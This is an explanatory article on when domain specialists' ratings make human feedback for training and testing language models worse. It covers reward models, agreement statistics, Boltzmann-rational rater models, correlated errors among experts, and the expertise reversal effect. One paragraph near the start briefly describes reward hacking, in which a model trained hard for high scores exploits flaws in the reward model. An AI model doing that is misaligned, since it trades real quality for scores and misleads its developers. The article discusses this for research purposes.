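# When domain expertise makes human feedback worse

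## How specialists' ratings are used to train and test AI models

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human judgments of their answers. A person either picks the better of two answers to the same question or scores a single answer. Developers call these judgments human feedback. In the early 2020s, much of it came from crowd workers, whom developers recruit through online platforms for short paid tasks. Developers now also pay physicians, lawyers, programmers and scientists, because they assume that people who know more about a subject give better feedback about it. This is often true, but in some settings specialists' judgments are less accurate, less consistent or less informative than those of careful people without special training.

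Below, a specialist rater is someone with training or work experience in the subject of the answers. A generalist rater is careful and works from instructions but has no special training in that subject. A label is any judgment either of them records.

### From a judgment to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then to imitate answers that people have written. After that, it learns from people's comparisons of different answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of two models' answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and told the user to check a recent source, since political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer. This kind of judgment is called a preference comparison,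 and a training set may hold tens of thousands of them.

The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how good a human would find an answer. The usual method is to replace a language model's final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. A logistic formula converts the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a rater prefers one answer. Because the formula uses only this difference, comparisons show how much better one answer is than another, but not whether either is good.

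In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Developers add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because a model trained hard for high scores will otherwise learn to produce answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. No human needs to read the new answers, so raters' habits matter a great deal. If specialists always favor answers in textbook vocabulary, the reward model can apply that preference to questions no specialist saw.

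*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia built a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from one being "much better" to the other being "much better", and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. The team dropped any pair if a rater found neither answer valid. For the rest, it kept the three judgments that agreed best and used their rounded average as the label, unless those three were more than two points apart, in which case it dropped the pair. This filter removes careless clicks, but it also removes the judgment of a lone rater who spotted an error the others missed, and it lets through any mistake that all the raters made.

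Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on these training methods that almost all developers train on comparisons and keep scores for single answers as supplementary data. He adds that a developer can also turn scores into comparisons by pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

Scores matter more for testing. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 sample responses. Researchers turn the physicians' feedback into rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet, and measure new models against them. Physicians cannot apply a rubric to every answer from every version of a model, so developers often use another language model as an automated judge and check its grades against those of specialists. The medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026) used two separate groups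 for this, one of 90 physicians and one of 45. Each group made 82,500 matched decisions about whether an answer met a criterion, and the agreement between the groups was the standard for the automated judge. A judge that does well by this standard grades as physicians do, including where physicians are wrong.

The same few specialists often help with both training and testing. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on the twelve weeks one researcher spent inside a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Teaching consultants supplied example conversations for training and helped write the scoring criteria, and the team combined their reviews with its own judgment and automated scores. The consultants tired of the repetitive tasks and struggled to write criteria for a technology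 they knew little about. In an arrangement like this, a specialist's mistaken belief can enter both the training examples and the test, and the test then won't catch it.

### Why developers turned to specialists

*Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that for its 2022 research Anthropic, the company behind Claude, hired mainly US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. It picked those who produced the most and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. Three years later, Wang and colleagues asked that raters of science questions have a relevant degree and that raters of code have work experience in software engineering. They explain that users now bring models harder problems, such as long debugging sessions instead of requests for a few lines of code, and that useful feedback on the answers takes deep knowledge of the subject. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) adds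 that language models increasingly do the simple labeling that once took large crowds, which leaves people to work on the difficult cases.

The first reason is hard to dispute in clear cases, since someone who cannot read a program will not find the bug in it. As evidence that specialists' labels remain valuable, Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists despite having the strongest models. That is evidence of what those companies believe, but not of how specialists would compare with generalists who had good instructions and time to look things up.

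The belief is common outside the companies too. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. The researchers regarded human experts as the gold standard, but seven said that cost, time or similar limits kept them from using experts regularly. Harvey and colleagues also note that "gold labels", which researchers treat as the truth when measuring other raters' accuracy, often come from experts. This makes it hard to test whether specialists are better, since a specialist who makes the same mistake as the gold labelers is scored as correct. A fair test needs a reference answer established independently of the raters being tested, such as a later laboratory result or a program's behavior when it runs.

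### Five ways for labels to be worse

In a hypothetical test, four people choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs about drug doses. One answer in each pair gives the dose that doctors currently recommend, and the other gives a dose from a withdrawn guideline. Two of the raters are physicians who trained under the old guideline, and they choose the old dose every time. The other two are generalists who look the doses up. Each gets 70 pairs right, and they agree with each other on 60.

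*Accuracy* is the share of labels that match the reference answer, which is 0% for the physicians and 70% for the generalists. *Agreement* between raters is 100% for the physicians and 60% for the generalists. A developer without reference answers can measure only agreement, so they would keep the physicians.

*Consistency over time* is how often a rater gives the same label to the same item on another day. The physicians would also score perfectly on this measure. Researchers seldom measure it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported it. Measuring it would help explain why raters disagree. If two specialists disagree but each repeats their own earlier labels, they probably hold different views of what a good answer is. If each specialist's own labels also change, much of the disagreement is noise.

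*Calibration* is the match between how confident a rater is and how often the rater is right. Generalists who say they are 70% sure and are right on 70 pairs in 100 are well calibrated. If the physicians say they are 95% sure but are right far less often, they are badly calibrated. Such overconfidence does damage when a developer gives confident labels more weight or sends only the doubtful ones to a second reader.

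*Informativeness* is how much a label reduces uncertainty about the quantity the model is meant to learn. It depends on the question as much as on the rater. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a reward model already puts 99% probability on the right answer, a label from a rater who never errs adds only about 0.08 bits on average. A rater who is right three times in four adds more, about 0.19 bits, if the model considers both answers equally likely. Anyone who knew that the two physicians' labels were always wrong could reverse them to get the right answers, but standard reward-model training treats labels as correct, so the model would learn the old dose.

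### Coefficients of agreement

Since reference answers are scarce, most published figures on label quality measure agreement between raters. The simplest measure, percent agreement, is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It includes matches that happen by chance. Suppose the answers in the dose example are listed in random order and each rater picks the first one half the time. Two raters who ignored the text would then agree on about 50 pairs in 100.

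Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label, and divides by the largest possible value of that difference. The generalists' kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20, and the physicians' is 1. The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the others. Two graders who each pass 95 answers in 100 will agree on about 90 in 100 by chance, so 92% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.16.

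Kappa suits two fixed raters who both label every item, which is rare in large labeling projects. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a graded scale, it can count two ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formulas for all these measures and the conditions each requires. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents, which he chose to cover the main kinds of failure, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement figure.

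For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which directly estimates reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the rated items rather than differences between raters or chance. It has several versions, and the choice can affect whether a harsh grader is detected. Suppose one lawyer scores every answer two points lower than a colleague does. The "consistency" version ignores the offset because both lawyers rank the answers alike, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it as error. Neither version detects severity that both lawyers share. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing both versions, since a consistency figure well above the absolute one is a sign of systematic bias between raters.

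The same limit applies to every agreement coefficient here. James warns that groups of experts with similar backgrounds may agree strongly while amplifying their shared biases. The two physicians with a kappa of 1 are the extreme case.

### Averaging several raters

Developers rarely rely on one rater per item, so the reliability of an average often matters more than that of an individual. The Spearman–Brown formula links the two. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k such raters has reliability

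kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Three specialists with a reliability of 0.5 each have a combined reliability of (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. It takes nine generalists with a reliability of 0.25 each to reach 0.75. If a specialist costs more than three times as much as a generalist, the nine generalists are cheaper. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawing ability in language models, uses the formula to find the smallest number of raters that reaches a reliability of 0.75. The formula's predictions can also be accurate. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantics that uses human ratings, the formula's limits on reliability matched a separate estimate, made by splitting the raters into two halves, to within 0.005.

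It assumes that each added rater is as reliable as the existing ones and equally correlated with them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of AI judges that do not quite meet this condition, and treats the result as an upper bound. Specialists present a worse problem. Researchers estimate r from the correlation between raters' scores, so a shared error, which raters with the same training tend to make, counts as real information about the answers. Hiring more raters from the same background pushes the computed reliability toward 1 while the average settles on the shared error. For example, adding ten more physicians from the era of the old guideline would not correct the dose.

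### Worse for which purpose

Which labels are worse also depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. Wang and colleagues asked their programmers to judge whether code had enough comments to be readable. An experienced engineer and a first-year student will answer that differently, and each may be right about their own needs. More broadly, Lambert lists among the field's open questions whether labels that people produce as paid work carry over to the model's users.

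The gap could matter most in health. OpenAI had physicians write answers to representative health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and had a separate panel of physicians compare them with its models' answers. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above those of the physicians. Physicians are well placed to judge whether an answer is medically correct, but the panel also rated communication. More than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and most of them are surely not physicians. A specialist who judges correctness very well can still mispredict what a worried parent will understand or be able to act on. The physician's communication rating is therefore a prediction, to be checked against what the parent actually took from the answer.

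## Mathematical models of when expert labels are less informative

The physicians in the dose example gave bad labels because they held a mistaken belief. Mathematical models of raters point to two less obvious problems. A specialist can be so accurate that their labels no longer show how much better one answer is than another, and specialists can make such similar mistakes that averaging their scores improves accuracy little. A model can be used to prove that a problem follows from its assumptions, but not that real raters meet those assumptions.

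### The Boltzmann-rational rater

Most of these models share one account of how people choose, which researchers call the Boltzmann-rational rater, after a formula from physics. Suppose that answer i is better than answer j by some amount, the gap, in the units of a reward model's scores. The probability that the rater picks i is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)).

The number β (beta) stands for the rater's accuracy. A rater with a β of 0 picks at random, and a rater with a very high β almost always picks the better answer. Raters also make more mistakes when the gap between the two answers is small. With a β of 1, the rater picks the better answer 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3.

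This is the logistic formula from reward-model training with β added. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that leaving β out is the same as setting it to 1 for everyone.

### Why a rater who never errs can reveal less

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, studied which rater a learning algorithm should query when every rater's β is known. They found that a less accurate rater is often more informative than the one with the highest β. Suppose one answer is slightly better than another. A rater who never errs picks it every time, just as they would if it were far better. A rater who sometimes confuses close answers might pick it 70 times in 100, and the algorithm can infer from that rate that the gap is small.

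Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the possible rewards, called a belief, and updates it by Bayes' theorem after each label. Before each question, it calculates how far the belief would be from the truth, on average, after a label from each rater. It then selects the rater whose label would give the smallest expected error. The expected reduction in error is the value of information of that rater's label.

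The best rater to query depends on the algorithm's current belief about which answer is better. If the belief favors neither answer, the most accurate rater is best. The most accurate rater is also best when the belief is very broad, because one reliable label then rules out a large share of the possibilities. Once the belief is narrow and lies mostly on one side of zero, an accurate rater's label is predictable and adds little information. For some beliefs of this kind, Barnett and colleagues calculated that a rater with a β of about 1 was the best choice.

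They also proved that the belief converges on the truth after enough random comparisons if every rater's β is positive and finite. The proof fails for a rater who never errs, because any two sets of scores that rank the answers alike predict the same choices from that rater.

The test of the algorithm used 21 simulated raters with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The raters compared restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans, and the algorithm learned how much each feature mattered. Each of the 100 runs had 100 questions. Choosing raters by the value of information gave more accurate beliefs than always using the most accurate rater, always using one with a β of 1, or picking at random. The algorithm started with high-β raters and moved to lower-β ones as its belief narrowed.

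The "less accurate" raters in this simulation were still very accurate. The features' weights ranged from −10 to 10, and two of the features ranged from 1 to 10, so two restaurants often differed by 20 points or more. At a gap of 20, even a rater with a β of 0.2, the lowest value above zero, is right 98% of the time. The simulation therefore supports asking someone who wavers on close calls, but not replacing a cardiologist with someone who guesses.

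### How much a label reveals about the gap

Fisher information, a standard measure in statistics, puts numbers on the effect. It describes how sharply the probability of a label changes with the quantity one wants to estimate. If it doubles, half as many labels give the same precision. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives it for a single comparison:

information about the gap = β² × p × (1 − p),

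where p is the probability that the rater picks the better answer. A higher β raises the result through β², since an accurate rater's choices respond more sharply to a change in the gap. It also lowers the result through p × (1 − p), which falls toward zero as the choices become predictable. The table shows the balance for a true gap of 1.

| β | How often the rater is right | Fisher information about the gap | Odds from one label on which answer is better |
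|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 11 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 148 to 1 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.021 | 2,981 to 1 |

To estimate the gap as precisely as 100 labels from the rater with a β of 2.4 would, a developer needs about 2,000 labels from the rater with a β of 8. Even that understates the difficulty, because there is a 97% chance that this rater's first 100 labels contain no mistakes, in which case they show only that the gap is not tiny. More accurate raters are more informative in the last column, where one answer is known to be better by exactly 1 and the labels are used only to identify which one. A single label from the most accurate rater practically settles that, while a label from the least accurate is weak evidence.

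The best β depends on the gap. Information is greatest when β times the gap is about 2.4, which corresponds to a rater who is right about 92% of the time. If the gap is 0.5, for example, the best β is 4.8. A specialist who is ideal for a hard pair can therefore be too accurate for an easy one. Below 92%, any gain in accuracy adds information about both the size of the gap and its direction.

Ordinary raters seem to be below that point on average. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) cite three influential projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 75% to 87% of the time. Those averages include easy pairs on which nearly everyone was right, but developers hire specialists mainly for hard pairs. On hard pairs, more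 accuracy should usually help under the model.

Knowing how much better one option is than another is useful only when it can change a decision. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, papers on benchmarks 5 and papers on theory 1. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth 6, the order of the three topics would be the same, but the second conference would have the higher average, 5.2 to 5.0. A professor who never errs would rank the topics identically in both cases, so the rankings alone could not determine which conference the system should recommend.

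Freedman and colleagues point out that a noisier professor can sometimes be more informative here, but their noisy professor has a β of 0.01 and prefers applications to benchmarks only 50.7% of the time. By the Fisher formula, the system would need about 40,000 of that professor's labels to estimate the gap with a standard error of 1. A professor with a β of 0.8 would be far more useful than either the noisy one or the near-perfect one with a β of 50.

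### Where the argument can fail

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a general version of the result. With unlimited data, a developer can learn the sizes of reward differences from comparisons with Boltzmann errors, but only an order from error-free comparisons. They warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the errors. The rater must err more often as the gap shrinks, at a rate the developer knows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an alternative in which the rater errs with a fixed probability on every pair, as people do when they click the wrong button. The developer then can't learn anything about the gap from the error rate, and a noisier rater only makes the feedback less informative.

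Real raters' mistakes can also depend on something other than the size of the quality gap between two answers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements to an answer, one that fixes an obvious spelling error and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Raters might choose the better answer nearly every time in both cases, and the formula would then score the two improvements as equally large. Xing describes the reverse problem, in which the gap is large but hard to see. If one of two fluent answers contains a dangerous drug interaction, generalists who don't know about it will split about evenly, and the formula will score the answers as nearly equal.

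The argument for noisier raters holds only if raters see the difference between two answers and waver because it is small. Generalists in medicine or law will often err because they cannot see the difference at all, and this is probably the most serious objection where subject knowledge matters. Their mistakes then make a serious flaw look trivial, so a specialist's labels are stronger evidence of which answer is better and by how much.

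#### Unknown accuracy

The developer must also know each rater's β. Xing shows that labels alone determine only the product of β and the gap, even if the developer collects more labels of the same kind. For example, a rater who picks one answer 92% of the time could have a β of 2.4 and face a gap of 1, or a β of 1 and a gap of 2.4.

Several methods estimate β using information beyond the feedback itself. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a known goal, asked for feedback as if that goal were their own, and fitted β to the results. They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then gives mistakes too much weight. Suppose a rater picks the worse of two answers whose rewards differ by 1. A learner that assumes a β of 1 assigns this choice a probability of 27% and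 changes its belief modestly. A learner that assumes a β of 5 assigns it a probability of only 0.7%, so it is much more likely to abandon a correct belief. A developer who assumes that specialists hardly ever err therefore risks this outcome each time a specialist makes a mistake.

Freedman and colleagues propose giving every rater the same pair repeatedly. If a specialist picks the better answer 95% of the time and a generalist 80%, their log odds are 2.94 and 1.39, so the specialist's β is about 2.1 times as high. In simulations the method had a mean squared error of 0.061. That is a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale where the better rater is 1, though Freedman and colleagues call it accurate. People may also remember a repeated pair and copy their earlier answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

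*REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability while training the model, without reference answers. It ranked the annotators correctly in all fifteen tests, but its estimates were poor on tasks with only two choices, the usual format for preference comparisons. In one such test, it gave a reliable annotator a score of just 0.28.

Standard training avoids that problem by using a β of 1 for everyone, but this creates a separate way for specialists to make a reward model worse. Suppose that answer A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. Specialists with a β of 3 compare B with C, while generalists with a β of 0.4 compare the other two pairs. In 100 comparisons of each pair, B beats C about 95 times, A beats B about 60 times and A beats C about 69 times. For every pair, most raters choose the better answer. But when every pair has the same number of comparisons, the standard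 formula ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B first with 135 wins and A second with 129. Xing proved that differences in accuracy can reverse a ranking in this way. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not fix the error, but the developer could avoid it by having both groups rate all three pairs in equal numbers.

#### One label, one goal and two buttons

Raters' error rates can be estimated only if several labels bear on the same gap. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically compare any two answers only once. A reward model can pool similar pairs, but the result then depends on correctly identifying which pairs are similar. Xing measured how much one label reveals, using an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the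 true gaps. A label carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, since people took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest gaps. Developers who want to know the size of a gap may therefore learn more by recording response times than by using less accurate raters.

The raters must also share one idea of a good answer. If 70% prefer a short answer and 30% a thorough one because they want different things, the split would remain even if everyone judged perfectly. Xing tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares language models, and found that no single score per model could have produced them. The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and may come from mixing many kinds of questions and voters, so it does not show that differences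 in accuracy are the cause.

Much of the case against the near-perfect rater applies to forms that offer only two choices, and it weakens most when raters can say more than which answer they prefer. A specialist who can answer "about the same" or "slightly better" can report a small gap directly, without making mistakes. Nvidia's raters had such a scale, and Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for an improvement. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) adds ties to the rater model and finds that ignoring them distorts the measured strength of preferences, although no human dataset with ties was available to test this.

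### Raters whose accuracy depends on the subject

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) makes each rater's β depend on the question, whereas the models so far have given each rater a single β. Each of its four simulated raters is most accurate in one area, and the rater's β falls toward zero outside it. Some questions lie outside everyone's area, especially those that compare behavior from one area with behavior from another. In practice, if one answer covered a patient's medical options and the other covered the same patient's legal rights, a doctor and a lawyer might each be able to judge only one of the two answers.

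They used the raters to train two simulated robots, one that balances a pole on a cart and one that walks. When the algorithm asked a random rater each question, the average final score was 396 for the pole and 259 for the walker. When it always asked the rater with the highest β for that question, the averages rose to 756 and 890. The walking result is clear, but the pole result is less so because scores varied widely and there were only five runs.

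The two simulations compared the most accurate raters with different alternatives, so this result need not contradict Barnett and colleagues', though it seems to. In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulation, a rater chosen at random is often close to guessing, while the low-β raters in Barnett and colleagues' restaurant simulation were reliable on most pairs. Together, the results suggest that a developer should first avoid raters who know nothing about the question, and should worry about excessive accuracy only when all the remaining raters are very good.

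A specialist's title does not show which questions they can judge accurately. Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave their algorithm the true β for every question and note that this would be impossible with real people. A developer who assigns a cardiologist to all medical questions will set β too high for those on skin disease. Ghosal and colleagues found this kind of overestimate the most harmful.

### Biased choices that reveal more than rational ones

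A Boltzmann-rational rater is never more likely to be wrong than right, because β cannot be negative. The model therefore cannot describe the physicians who always chose the withdrawn dose. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers β for each comparison in which a language model flags the rater's choice as possibly biased. This reduces the influence of biased labels, but even a label that is almost certainly biased counts slightly in favor of the answer the rater chose.

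In principle, a biased person's behavior can reveal more about what they want than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and measured how much their behavior revealed about their preferences. In one example, a driver who plans well merges the same way whether or not they care about speed, so the merge doesn't show which they prefer. A shortsighted driver who cares about speed leaves the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cares less merges normally. In the simulation, drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.696 out of a possible 1.386 units of information about their preferences, compared with 0.004 for those who planned seven steps ahead.

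Chan and colleagues also proved that biased behavior can reveal everything in some situations where rational behavior reveals nothing. One of their proofs uses Boltzmann errors as the bias, so it covers the same effect Barnett and colleagues found. In simulations on small random problems, all but one of the biases they tried could make behavior more informative than rational behavior, if the bias had the right strength and the learner modeled it correctly.

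That last condition is demanding. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that treated biased people as merely noisy often did worse than if it had ignored their behavior. Knowing the type of bias was often enough to improve on this, even if the learner misjudged the bias's strength. But Ghosal and colleagues found that the noisy model works tolerably for biased people. The difference may come from β, which Chan and colleagues fixed at 10 and Ghosal and colleagues fitted to the data. With a low fitted β, the learner draws weaker conclusions from behavior that its model does not explain.

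Chan and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from simulated actions rather than labels. It suggests that a specialist's bias is harmful mainly while it is unknown, and usually nobody has looked for one.

### Errors that specialists share

When a developer averages several raters' scores, the relation between the raters' mistakes matters as much as the size of each mistake. Let s² be the variance of one rater's errors around the reference answer, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two raters' errors. For n raters, the variance of the average error is

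s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n.

The formula comes from the variance of the summed errors, which consists of n variances of s² and n × (n − 1) covariances of ρ × s². Averaging divides this total by n². The result can also be written as ρ × s² + (1 − ρ) × s² / n, and adding raters shrinks only the second term. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the first term as a constant error due to correlation.

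In an invented example, specialists have smaller errors than generalists, with an s² of 0.5 instead of 1. But the specialists trained together, so their errors have a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.1 for generalists.

| Raters averaged | Error variance, specialists | Error variance, generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| 10 | 0.320 | 0.190 |
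| No limit | 0.300 | 0.100 |

One specialist is much better than one generalist, and three specialists still beat three generalists, but four generalists beat four specialists. Five generalists reach 0.28, which no number of these specialists can match. However many specialists are averaged, the result is worth at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent specialists. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this way of counting to work by Kish in 1965. It also cites two studies in which more capable language models had more strongly correlated errors, so high ability and shared error can occur together, at least in machines.

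The specialists in this example are still useful. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, the average of two specialists and two generalists has an error variance of about 0.24, lower than that of four raters of either kind. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* reaches a similar conclusion for groups of like-minded experts, where the best method is to average within each group and then take a weighted average of the groups.

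The formula leaves out errors that are the same on every item. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) accounts for them by measuring accuracy as the average squared error, which includes the square of any bias that all the raters share. If every specialist scores every answer 0.5 too high, this bias adds 0.25 to the error, however many specialists there are. In a preference comparison, such an offset cancels out because it applies to both answers, but a bias toward certain answers, such as those that cite the withdrawn guideline, does not.

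Whether real specialists resemble the ones in the table depends on s² and ρ, and a developer cannot calculate either from agreement alone. To measure them, the developer would need at least two raters from each group to score every item, and independent reference answers from which to calculate each rater's error. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures the errors of AI judges against trusted labels in this way.

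The sample must also be large. With two generalists and 100 items, a measured error correlation of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could be 0.3. At 0.3, averaging an unlimited number of generalists would still leave an error variance of 0.3, and specialists would have lower error at every panel size. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.3.

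## Experiments on giving detailed guidance to people who already know the subject

A rater's accuracy also depends on the instructions. Developers can write labeling guidelines with definitions, worked examples and a rule for each score. Research on teaching has found that guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who already know the subject, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. More detailed guidelines may therefore not improve every rater's labels.

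### Why guidance can get in an expert's way

Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller set out the usual explanation in a 2003 review. Working memory can hold only a few new items at a time. Beginners don't yet know which details matter or what to do next, so they must search for a way forward, which fills their working memory. Good guidance makes that search unnecessary. Experts can rely on stored knowledge instead. If the guidance repeats what they know, they still have to read it, match it to their knowledge and reconcile any differences in wording or order. This takes up working memory they could have used for the task.

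In experiments covered by the review, electrical trainees studied circuit diagrams with or without built-in written explanations. Inexperienced trainees learned more with the text because they could not make sense of the diagram alone. More experienced trainees learned more from the diagram alone and reported less mental effort, because they did not need the text and found it hard to ignore.

Danielle McNamara and colleagues offered a rival explanation in 1996, after an experiment in which students read about heart disease. Students who knew little did best with a text that spelled out every connection, but those who knew more did better on questions that required inference when the text left gaps. McNamara and colleagues argued that the gaps made knowledgeable readers think harder. On this account, a full explanation lets them read passively rather than overloading them.

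If the first explanation is right, long labeling guidelines draw a specialist's attention away from the answer being rated. If the second is right, the specialist mainly ends up with a shallower understanding of the guidelines, which may still be enough to apply them.

In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 60 studies of the effect, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Learning and the Brain's account of the meta-analysis for teachers, reports that learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with a lot of support than with a little, while learners with more prior knowledge did 0.428 worse. If scores follow a bell curve, the average knowledgeable learner who got little support outscored about two thirds of the knowledgeable learners who got a lot. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker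 in languages and the humanities.

These effects are medium-sized and run in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. But the studies measured how much people learned, not how well they rated anything. Their "experts" were often only more advanced students. A physician with fifteen years of practice knows far more than a student in the second half of a course, and isn't reading the labeling guidelines to learn medicine.

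Guidelines also contain information that subject knowledge doesn't provide. A pharmacist doesn't need a paragraph on why kidney disease changes a dose, and according to the first explanation, that paragraph might get in the way. But the pharmacist can't know, without being told, whether the developer wants an answer with the right dose and a missing warning to score 3 or 4. The theory predicts harm from the paragraph but not from the scoring rule. The claim that detailed guidelines make specialists' labels worse is therefore only a hypothesis, and even in theory it applies to only part of what guidelines contain.

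Guidance may also stop helping experts without harming them. The 2026 tutorial *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* gives one example of harm and one of little effect. Experts learned more from animations without explanatory text, which is a true reversal. Showing correct examples before faulty ones helped novices but made little difference to experts. In the second case, a developer who gave everyone the longer version would waste some of the specialists' time but lose no accuracy.

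### Checklists for experts at work

A few studies have tested experts who were doing their job rather than learning it. *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013) tested whether a checklist would cause expertise reversal. Fifteen cardiology fellows with 8 to 11 years of experience reading electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, were given 18 difficult ones. They read 12 in their usual way, then rechecked six of these without a checklist and the other six with one. The checklist had five steps, such as calculating the heart rate and confirming the rhythm.

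Rechecking without the checklist removed a net 3 of 148 errors. With the checklist, the fellows removed 26 of 134. They took longer, 63 seconds instead of 35, but rated the mental effort about the same.

Sibbald and colleagues expected the fellows to do worse when they used the checklist from the start, since it might displace their own method. In that condition the fellows read six new recordings and made an average of 1.08 errors on each, compared with 1.58 when they worked in their usual way. The order of the conditions never changed, so practice may explain some of this improvement. The fellows also said they already used something like the checklist about two thirds of the time, so it conflicted little with their own method. A developer's guidelines could fit a specialist's habits much less well.

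Later studies of electrocardiograms were less favorable to checklists. In *Finding and fixing mistakes* (2014), clinicians at every level used a checklist to correct errors, and novices benefited most. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) found that checklists did not reduce errors overall, and that the effect did not differ significantly by level of training. Together, the three studies suggest that guidance helps experts less than novices, but none found that it made experts worse.

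### Checklists and overall ratings in clinical examinations

Medical school exams provide closer evidence than electrocardiogram reading, because examiners rate someone else's work. Medical schools have long argued about how examiners should score students. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between short stations, each with either a practical task or an actor playing a patient. Examiners either tick off actions on a checklist or give an overall rating, for example of how well the student organized the interview.

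Critics complain that checklists undervalue expert performance and that they make expert examiners less reliable. Only the second complaint is about the quality of the raters.

#### Whether checklists undervalue experts

The best-known evidence for the first complaint is *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), which tested medical students, family medicine residents and practicing family physicians. The practicing physicians got the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores. A likely reason is that experienced doctors ask the few questions that settle the diagnosis and skip others that the checklist rewards.

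This does not happen with every checklist. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, which used simulated pediatric emergencies, found that scores on both instruments rose slightly with training. The agreement coefficient between raters was above 0.9 for both.

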